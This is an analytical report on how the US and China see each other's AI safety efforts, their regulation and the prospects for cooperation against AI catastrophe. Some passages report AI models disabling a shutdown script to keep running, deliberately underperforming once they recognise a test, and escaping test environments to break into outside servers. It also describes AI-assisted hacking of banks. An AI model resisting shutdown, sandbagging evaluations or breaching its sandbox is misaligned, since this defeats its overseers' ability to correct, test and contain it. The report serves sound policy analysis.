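# China, the West and AI catastrophe: how each side's safety efforts are seen, and whether China could help avert disaster

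## What is the dispute about China and AI catastrophe?

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, and people in both countries fear that it could cause a catastrophe. An AI catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death, or a lasting loss of human control, caused by misuse of AI, an accident, loss of control over an AI system, or a war driven by AI. The dispute about China is mainly over whether Chinese AI is a source of catastrophic risk and whether anyone can avert a catastrophe without China.

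In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the first claim at length in a joint report. They compare Chinese AI models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees say a model is much harder to trace than a radio on a tower. Much of their case concerns commercial dependence and the copying of American technology, neither of which would be a catastrophe. The part relevant to catastrophe is their claim that Chinese developers are making ever more powerful hacking capabilities free to all.

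The second claim has appeared in diplomatic language since at least 2023, when China, the United States, the European Union and others signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), builds on that idea in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). He argues that no responsible country wants to unleash such a risk, and that this common interest in survival may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. The Diplomat (2024) published a different argument for the same claim, that the technical problems of AI safety are so hard that solving them probably takes the best researchers everywhere, including those in China. Some people therefore see China as a possible cause of catastrophe, while others see it as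 a source of help in preventing one.

Chinese AI models can be dangerous and China's cooperation can also be needed to avert catastrophe. The first claim is a reason to believe the second, because China's cooperation would matter much less if its models were harmless. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review makes both claims. It cites a count by Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China, that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported any safety test results alongside a release in the past year. It urges Beijing to demand more of its own industry if it wants to help set global rules. But neither claim settles what to do. China's help could be necessary but unavailable, and limits on what China may buy, meant to contain the danger from its models, may also make Chinese officials less willing to cooperate.

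### Four routes to catastrophe

The cases people cite in this debate are far smaller than a catastrophe, but they matter because they show how harm spreads from one country to another.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported that around the end of September 2026 someone broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, explained that the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese program that can look for weak points in a network and work out a path of attack. The security firm CrowdStrike found that ARTEX relied mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also found traces of a model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, and of the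 American model Grok 4.6 in sessions of Claude Code, an American programming tool. CrowdStrike believed the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. However, the clues to the attacker's name were inconsistent, and Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reported that police were still considering both a lone individual and an organised group.

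In an accident, an AI system does harm that nobody intended. In June 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) belonging to the American company OpenAI got into an Australian government data portal with information on the public health insurance that covers most Australians. The Australian public learned of it in September, according to The Business Times' *South Korea investigates possible use of AI in hacks on its banks* (2026).

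Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws on experts nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations, including China. It sets a higher bar, under which the system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. Nothing so far meets that bar, but there have been small-scale escapes. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke out of a test environment of the British government's AI Security Institute but did not go on to attack other companies' websites (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a sealed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Chatham House's *What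 the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) treats the episode as an example of a long-predicted failure, in which a machine pursues its task by means that nobody wanted. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but it too regards such tools as dangerous.

AI-driven war has the least evidence behind it, and its standard case is hypothetical. In that case, stray agents like OpenAI's get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing raises the same worry in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, writing that a malfunction, an unintended escalation and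 an attack may be hard to tell apart in a crisis.

Haste could also lead to war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the American broadcaster Voice of America (VOA) that the Chinese military hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. He also conceded, in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that concrete scenarios of how an AI error would start a war are still lacking. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, fears a third mechanism, in which a country attacks first because it believes a rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage from its AI.

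### Why one country's caution may not be enough

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The largest American developers mostly keep such models on their own computers and give customers access over the internet, so they can refuse requests or close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it. Chinese companies have released many of the leading open-weight models. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall sees their popularity as a sign that safeguards achieve little when they depend on the developer.

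A recent example illustrates the argument against relying on one country's caution. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from general release. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, Zhipu's newest model, whose weights are public, could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level, and a user could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The comparison comes from an American developer that competes with Zhipu, so it warrants some caution, but the American standards agency NIST also identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. If the comparison holds, Anthropic's restraint delayed general access to this level of capability by only about five months. After that, anyone in any country with a copy of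 Zhipu's model could decide how to use it, and a developer cannot recall copies. Ding and Anderson report a CrowdStrike finding that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

The same reasoning applies to caution in China. Some Chinese developers have recently become more careful. Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models, and Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights. These steps would not have kept an American company's agents out of an Australian government portal.

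Developers can train a weaker model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee says much of China's apparent progress depends on distilling American models without permission. To the extent that this is right, slower progress by leading American developers would also slow those following them, and American caution would achieve more than the Mythos example suggests.

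Governments have so far relied heavily on export controls, which limit selling a technology to foreigners or giving them access to it. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced AI chips, though it licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200. China has restricted exports of rare earths, which are needed to make chips, and in October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Chatham House objects that such measures, on either side, govern who may have AI but not what the AI does. The OpenAI models that escaped in July ran on American chips in an American data centre, where no export control applied.

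### Who takes part

The Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping sets China's direction on AI. A major party document of July 2024 called for a system to oversee AI safety. In November 2026 Xi told President Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet and AI. TC260, a committee under the CAC, writes many of the technical standards for AI. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad, and its officials led the Chinese delegation at a first round of AI talks with the United States in Geneva in 2024. The developers that come up most often are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has ties to the state,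 produces a large share of China's technical safety research. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, tracks what Chinese developers and officials do about safety.

Translation complicates all of them. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security" (Sheehan 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*), so a Chinese text on AI *anquan* may be about extreme risks, ordinary cybersecurity or the control of political content. China's scientists also disagree among themselves. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Wen Gao, who has briefed the party's Politburo on AI, called human-level AI a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao, China's most eminent computer scientist, wanted research to shift urgently towards safety.

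On the Western side, the White House decides on chip exports, conducts talks with Beijing and has kept most oversight of American developers voluntary. The EU has a binding AI law, the AI Act. The United Kingdom hosted the Bletchley summit and has tried to become known for testing models, which its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does. The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The main developers, all American, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

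"The West" is therefore shorthand for several positions. Chatham House advises Britain not to follow if Washington tightens its restrictions on Chinese AI, because small British firms depend on cheap open-weight models. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners agreed to protect their AI supply chains and stop the smuggling of sensitive technology. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists Britain, Japan, India and Qatar among the signatories, but no member of the EU. Allies are also divided over access to the technology. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency waited weeks for an invitation to use Mythos.

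### The main camps

One camp puts winning the AI race first. "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," Trump said in July 2026. The strategic reasoning comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects AI far beyond human ability to give its owner a military advantage comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons, which would make second place intolerable. There is a similar view in China, where officials and advisers like to repeat a party phrase that Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

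Others would keep up the pressure while holding narrow talks. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, worked to preserve the American lead, the size of which is disputed. He writes in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that such intense competition is why diplomacy is essential. Proposals in this camp usually concern dangers that neither government wants, especially from groups that no state controls. A contributor to ChinaFile suggests starting with biological weapons, where the two countries might agree to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Sheehan points to a Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared with the Soviet Union technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations because it was safer if its enemy had it too. He thinks binding agreements on frontier AI are unlikely.

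Some advocates want broader cooperation. Greminger supports a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, under which states would agree on how to define the extreme risks, on minimum safeguards and on a collective response. *Competition alone won't secure the future of AI* (Lessig, 2026) excerpts a speech in Shanghai in which the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig said that governments and scientists must work together rather than retreat into rivalry. Chinese officials use similar language. Xi has called for "a symphony of international cooperation", and the foreign ministry's spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the American supply-chain agreement by opposing closed and exclusive groupings. Chatham House sees the Chinese offer as competitive too, because the new Shanghai-based organisation through which Xi promises cooperation would also serve to counterbalance American influence over the rules.

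A fourth camp wants a joint halt to the most dangerous AI development. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* asks Trump and Xi to negotiate a conditional treaty, and cites Yao's view that AI poses a greater threat to human existence than nuclear or biological weapons. In Congress, the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was addressing American lawmakers, but if only one country stopped, the others could continue, so a lasting halt would have to include China. Trump has ruled out "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

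The camps overlap in practice. The White House speaks of dominance and restricts chips, but in 2026 it also opened official talks with Beijing on AI risks. Some people reject the premise that all four camps share. Writers in Breakthrough Journal doubt that AI is about to act on motives of its own, and they expect its new risks to look much like old ones. But they accept that governments and criminals can do terrible damage with AI, so misuse across borders remains a problem even if they are right about the rest.

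## How does each side see the other's AI safety efforts?

Whether Washington and Beijing can work together on AI risk depends partly on what each believes the other's safety work is for. Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that leaders who know nothing about the other country's tests and safeguards will assume it has sacrificed safety to win, which adds to the pressure to race. He thinks people often wildly misunderstand each other's rules from a distance.

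### Western views of China

American politicians and executives often describe China as a reckless racer. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives two examples from the technology industry. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full page in The Washington Post telling him that America must win "the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate, said the Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" of the most critical technologies and has no interest in coexistence. Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026), a rebuttal in a Chinese state newspaper, cites two more remarks. In July 2026 Brian Mast,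 who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called China the "supervillain" of global AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a Chinese lead was a bigger risk than safety problems or job losses.

These claims are about what China wants and contain almost nothing about how Chinese developers test their models. A government could want to dominate AI and still fear losing control of it. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, also doubts the forecasts behind the claims. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he lists seven assumptions in an Anthropic paper that he considers unfounded, including that only the next two years will decide the competition.

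Other critics have concluded that China's safety rules are mainly about speech. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, argues that the rules put the regime's political security first. His argument is based on the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security".

Some in the West also suspect that China puts on a show of concern about AI for foreign audiences. Sheehan raised the possibility in 2024, when he discussed China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making, so China had a reason to sign whether or not its leaders were worried. The official US-China talks in Geneva in May 2024 did little to dispel the suspicion. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries,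 relays private complaints from some Americans that Beijing had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, and that the discussions never seriously engaged with the risks of frontier models.

A harsher version of this view is that China stirs up opposition to AI in the United States to slow its rival. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, relies on an OpenAI report that influence operations linked to China were targeting American debates about AI. When Senator Bernie Sanders invited Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to a panel on existential risk in April 2026, the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* called them "CCP-backed academics". The propaganda is a weak basis for judging the two scholars, because covert accounts that campaign against data centres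 provide no evidence about whether Xue is afraid of AI. Some of the alarm about China is also paid for. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to present China as a technological threat.

Concordia AI takes nearly the opposite view, that the West underrates China as a partner. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia recalled that after the launch of ChatGPT some influential people described AI as a zero-sum contest and claimed that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. The programme's introduction says that Chinese safety work is much more advanced than most people realise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence,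 collected encouraging official statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). One is a call at a Shanghai conference for a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". MIRI has a reason to look for good signs, because a halt would need China to take part. Andreessen also has a reason to be selective, since he opposes regulation and bad signs from China would support his case.

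Some people hold more than one of these views. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" and asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. In the same essay, he wrote that slowing AI down globally would require China's cooperation, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

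### Chinese views of the West

Beijing reacted to what the essay said about chips. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering" and confrontation would disrupt global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. The state-run Global Times went further, granting that the essay might look like a text about AI security but calling it a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. The newspaper had made a similar argument before in *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy*, which said the real threat was American interference with technological development.

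The charge that safety is a pretext for containment has some basis, since Amodei asked for a slowdown and for chip restrictions in the same text. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institution, says the obvious question from Beijing's perspective is what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's computing power. Chinese commentators also cite a longer history. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) traces it from the first Trump administration's blacklisting of Huawei to reports that the second had considered banning Chinese models outright. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Xi has objected in milder terms to the "overstretching" of national security. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers believe that Washington seeks guardrails when its lead is small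 and turns to pressure when its lead is large. Someone who believes this will take an American offer of safety talks as a sign that China has caught up, rather than as evidence that AI is dangerous.

Chinese critics also say that Western safety talk serves the companies that sell closed models. In August 2026 Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, contrasted Amodei's hopes of curing most diseases with Anthropic's plans for the largest stock market flotation in history. It asked how a company so sure it was saving humanity had come to stand for overreach, surveillance and hegemony. The surveillance charge comes from China's industry ministry, which alleged that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code sent users' location and identity data to remote servers without their consent. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* translates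 a commentary by the editors of the Beijing Cultural Review, who contrast America's "runaway tech capital" with DeepSeek's open-source path.

Chinese developers have also made a technical argument for openness. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found it in Zhipu's paper on an early language model, GLM-130B. The company proposed to defend against harm by involving more people in the technology instead of restricting access. But Chinese companies also use open models to win customers abroad, so both sides have a commercial interest in their own theory of safety. That interest is a reason to check each side's warnings, though the warnings may still be correct.

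Another complaint is that America is hasty and unregulated. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think their country already has a fairly comprehensive system of AI governance, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. They ask why Washington should lead the safety conversation, and some add that a country truly worried about frontier AI would first regulate its own developers. The American participants reply that California has a law on frontier models, SB 53, and that existing consumer-protection and cybersecurity rules already apply to AI. They also say that catastrophic risks must be addressed before anything happens, and that an accident in the United States would quickly spread to China.

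Trump made the Chinese case easier to argue in September 2026, when he called efforts to get his administration to slow down AI part of a "SICK conspiracy". China's defence ministry has also criticised the US, responding to reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. In TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin warned that the dystopia of the film *The Terminator* could come true. Lu and Cai (2025) offer a calmer academic criticism in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*. They describe American policy as "de-ethicised" and committed to minimal regulation, but see considerable room for cooperation on AI safety and on stopping the spread of intelligent weapons.

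Finally, some of China's leading scientists treat the Western warnings as science. In a 2021 paper, Wen Gao and his co-authors concluded that if AI improved itself until it far surpassed human abilities, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. In 2023 Andrew Yao and Xue Lan joined the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Yao and Xue are now prominent in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's self-described counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces CnAISDA to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. These scientists' opinions matter more than those of American academics might because, as Sheehan points out, Chinese advisory bodies consist largely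 of academics, and company executives have less say.

It is unclear how far the concern extends beyond these scientists. Xiao Qian, who has observed the unofficial talks from the Chinese side, criticises Washington's language of "winning the AI race" but writes that many experts on both sides share similar concerns about where AI is heading. Geopolitechs gives a first-hand account of such talks in which the two sides understood AI safety very differently. The Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and the loss of control over future agents, while the Chinese raised chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright. The two accounts may be compatible, since Xiao describes experts and Geopolitechs describes policymakers and people in industry.

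For AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and discussions about four Western essays on very powerful AI, including one that Amodei published in January 2026. In 85% of these pieces the writer took no position on the essay, and the usual tone was serious and sympathetic. Coverage of Amodei's essay probably reached more than a million readers, as did coverage of *AI 2027*, a scenario about a US-China race to superintelligence. The sample contains only people who chose to write about these essays, so it cannot show what the Chinese public thinks, and those who summarised an essay neutrally did not necessarily agree with it. The study also found no coherent state-led line on such AI in May 2026. That may have changed, at least for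 Amodei, given the attacks by Yuyuan Tantian and the Global Times a few months later.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* covers protection from both accidents and enemies, and in official use it extends to the security of the political system. Senior party leaders have said for years that AI should be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan judges from the context that they meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, not people's ability to control an AI system. China's first AI regulations required companies to evaluate the *anquan* of their algorithms in order to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic or social rights.

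A September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, shows how broadly the word "security" can be used. Chen warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security. He also warned that American models could find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, which endangers critical infrastructure. An American would see Chen as a censor after reading only the first warning, but as someone who shares Anthropic's worry after reading only the second.

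In a 2025 critique for the China Media Project, Colville argued that Chinese and American developers only appear to agree on AI safety. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a pledge on what the English version called "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took it as evidence of a surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers on safeguards. Colville compared the pledge with standards that the CAC, the internet regulator, issued in March 2025, to which ten of the 17 companies had contributed. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats the preservation of Uyghur culture as a possible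 threat to national unity.

Colville then tested this by asking three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur cultural preservation. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's efforts instead, while Alibaba's named some but also promoted official initiatives. One question to three models is a small test, but it shows the political requirements affecting the answers. Colville's larger objection is that such control is itself dangerous, because AI could help authoritarian governments shape public opinion. He counts this as a catastrophic risk, using the term more broadly than for mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

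Sheehan's work contains a reply, although he wrote part of it before the critique and does not address Colville. In the document of July 2024, the party put its call for AI oversight in a passage on disasters, food and drug safety, and biological hazards, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan infers from this that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind. The follow-up texts were less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy but no frontier risks, while an article in the party newspaper, the People's Daily, called for research into "frontier safety technology". Writing in 2026, Sheehan adds that Chinese regulators began by controlling information but have since used the same tools to label AI-generated content, restrict companion chatbots and start on safeguards for AI agents.

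Colville and Sheehan can both be right, because Colville shows what a chatbot has to pass before it can launch in China, while Sheehan is asking what the party leadership fears. The distinction is harder to draw when one system handles both content control and safety testing. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a state-linked institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, tested models on hazardous chemicals but filed the subject under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Such a test can show whether a model will discuss a forbidden subject, but not whether it makes a weapon easier to build than an internet search would, which is what American evaluators want to know.

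Translation can also cause false alarm when readers assume that *anquan* always means political control. The party's translators rendered the July 2024 clause as a call to "ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Chen calls in similar terms for a system to prevent and manage "AI security risks". The Chinese word is almost certainly *anquan* in both cases. If the party's translators had also chosen "security", many Western readers would have taken the clause for another censorship rule.

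Chinese readers face a different problem, because their media leave things out. Only 43% of the sources in the AI Frontiers study mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it was a central theme of all four essays. For Amodei's January essay the share was 18%. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of that essay but cut the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm replaced the party's name with "large state entities". According to AI Frontiers, editors probably made these cuts on their own initiative. As a result, many Chinese readers saw Amodei as a worried humanist in January, before the Global Times presented him as a cold warrior in September. Unofficial talks have begun to address such confusion, and Xiao lists clarifying terms among their subjects.

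### What the two countries' documents have in common

To test these impressions, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and had researchers fluent in both languages read them in the original. The documents included government policies, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that developers publish with new models. The team left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country says to its own people. The study is therefore a useful check on the suspicion that Chinese concern is a show for foreigners, though some of the company papers were surely written with foreign readers in mind.

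The team read each document line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method they addressed. Two researchers then separately rated how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence showed different understandings or emphases.

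| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
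| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The agreement is strongest on matters that have little to do with catastrophe, such as the reliability of AI products, which almost any government would want. The category most relevant to catastrophe, "dangerous capabilities", covers help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, persuasion, and a model's ability to copy itself or escape control. The researchers found fairly strong overlap on weapons, with more attention on the American side. In a 2024 standard, the Chinese standards committee TC260 mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but it removed the reference from a later draft. The researchers also found some Chinese concern about models that evade human control, though the American documents discussed this far more.

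These results fit neither the claim that China ignores extreme risks nor Clark's claim that it cares about the same ones. They are also less certain than the table suggests, because the researchers did not formally measure how consistently different people would have marked the same passage, and a rating of "moderate" leaves a lot to judgement. Two documents can also use the same term for different practices. For example, documents from both countries call for external audits, but the American texts emphasise the outsider's independence, while an Alibaba white paper presents outside testers as an option for companies that cannot do the testing themselves.

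Overlap between documents also doesn't show whether anyone carries out the policies, or whether they would survive a change of government. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from federal agencies and the White House, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump has since rescinded that order, so much of the American side of the comparison describes a policy the US government has dropped.

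## Whose laws do more about catastrophic risk?

China's government has more control over the launch of a chatbot than any Western government does. But Chinese regulators use it mainly to check for political and other unwanted content, and most of what they have written about weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI is not binding. The European Union and some American states have laws that address catastrophic risks, though they leave most of the testing to developers.

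### Launching a chatbot in China

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion, as almost any chatbot could, the company has to do a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch.

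The company starts by testing its model against a TC260 standard. The 2024 version requires the company to sample its training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Testers then ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. In another test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set on subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company can't pass with a model that avoids politics altogether.

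The company sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its lists of banned keywords and information about the training data. Officials there question the model themselves and pass the application to Beijing for a second review. The company can launch once the CAC has accepted the filing, and must then label what the model produces. Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, describes a mandatory national standard that requires both visual and non-visual labels on AI-generated content. The company must also stop and report any illegal output it finds.

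Nearly all of this concerns content. The questions about terrorism and violence could catch a model that readily explains how to make a bomb, and the checks on training data could remove some dangerous material. But the tests cover only a chatbot's answers. They don't measure whether an agent can break into a network, whether the model would give a competent biologist real help with a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

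The measures also don't cover anything a company does before it offers a service to the public. In 2025 a group of Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, including staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, described the system in *Science*. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, they wrote that Chinese regulation focuses on AI service providers and exempts scientific research and open-sourcing models. They saw this as good for innovation but suggested more caution with frontier models, because misuse of open-source models could create "extreme risks". A company can therefore train a model and use it internally, or publish its weights, without filing anything. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, so a rule like China's would not have applied to them.

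Still, CAC officials examine models before launch and can block them, and American regulators have no equivalent power. If TC260 added hacking or biology to the standard tests, the CAC could probably make companies take them without a new law.

### TC260's safety framework

TC260 addresses catastrophic risks in a separate, non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a toolbox and says that the CAC, which has not rushed to issue new binding rules, keeps its influence through the annual updates. In a state television interview reposted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called the newest version a yardstick that regulators can use to measure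 companies.

The part on loss of control has changed a great deal. In version 1.0, TC260 said it could not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Version 2.0 added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that TC260 also proposed leaving the final decision to people at critical stages and having circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

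Those two versions described something that might happen one day, but TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says some of it has already happened. TC260 cites industry reports of a model that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of models that deliberately performed worse once they recognised a test. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. TC260 names no company, but the breakout closely resembles OpenAI's escape in July. It notes that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable, which is a problem for China because its regulators depend on them. The preface adds that AI is showing signs of improving itself, and that people need to watch whether its development will outpace their ability to foresee and control it.

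TC260 acknowledged in version 1.0 that AI could help malicious actors learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In version 2.0 it added that one way this might happen is through models that look up documents before they answer, and it advised developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. Developers can act on that advice, but it doesn't tell them how to test whether a finished model could still help someone make a weapon. In September 2026, AI Safety in China reported that the CAC had flagged both biological risks from AI and loss of control.

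TC260 warns in version 3.0 that attackers can now carry out complex hacking operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and could build weapons that attack networks by themselves. It also considers an agent that launches an attack without being told to while pursuing a legitimate task. It says that, in a severe case, this could cause a large-scale incident without warning.

The framework has been weakest on open weights. Version 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks, according to Sheehan and Singer, and it warned that criminals would find it easier to train malicious models. But TC260 proposed only to strengthen the assessment of flaws that spread from one model to others, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Version 3.0 admits that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models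 because outsiders can hardly audit their safety rules. The television interviewer said 3.0 lists prohibited acts for people who download and use open-source models. Such a list may deter companies, but probably not criminals, and certainly not criminals abroad.

Catastrophe is one concern among many in these documents. In version 3.0, TC260 calls innovation the first priority, and it counts foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, lists other concerns with no equivalent in American documents, such as threats to state ideology, "cognitive warfare" and the destruction of cultural diversity.

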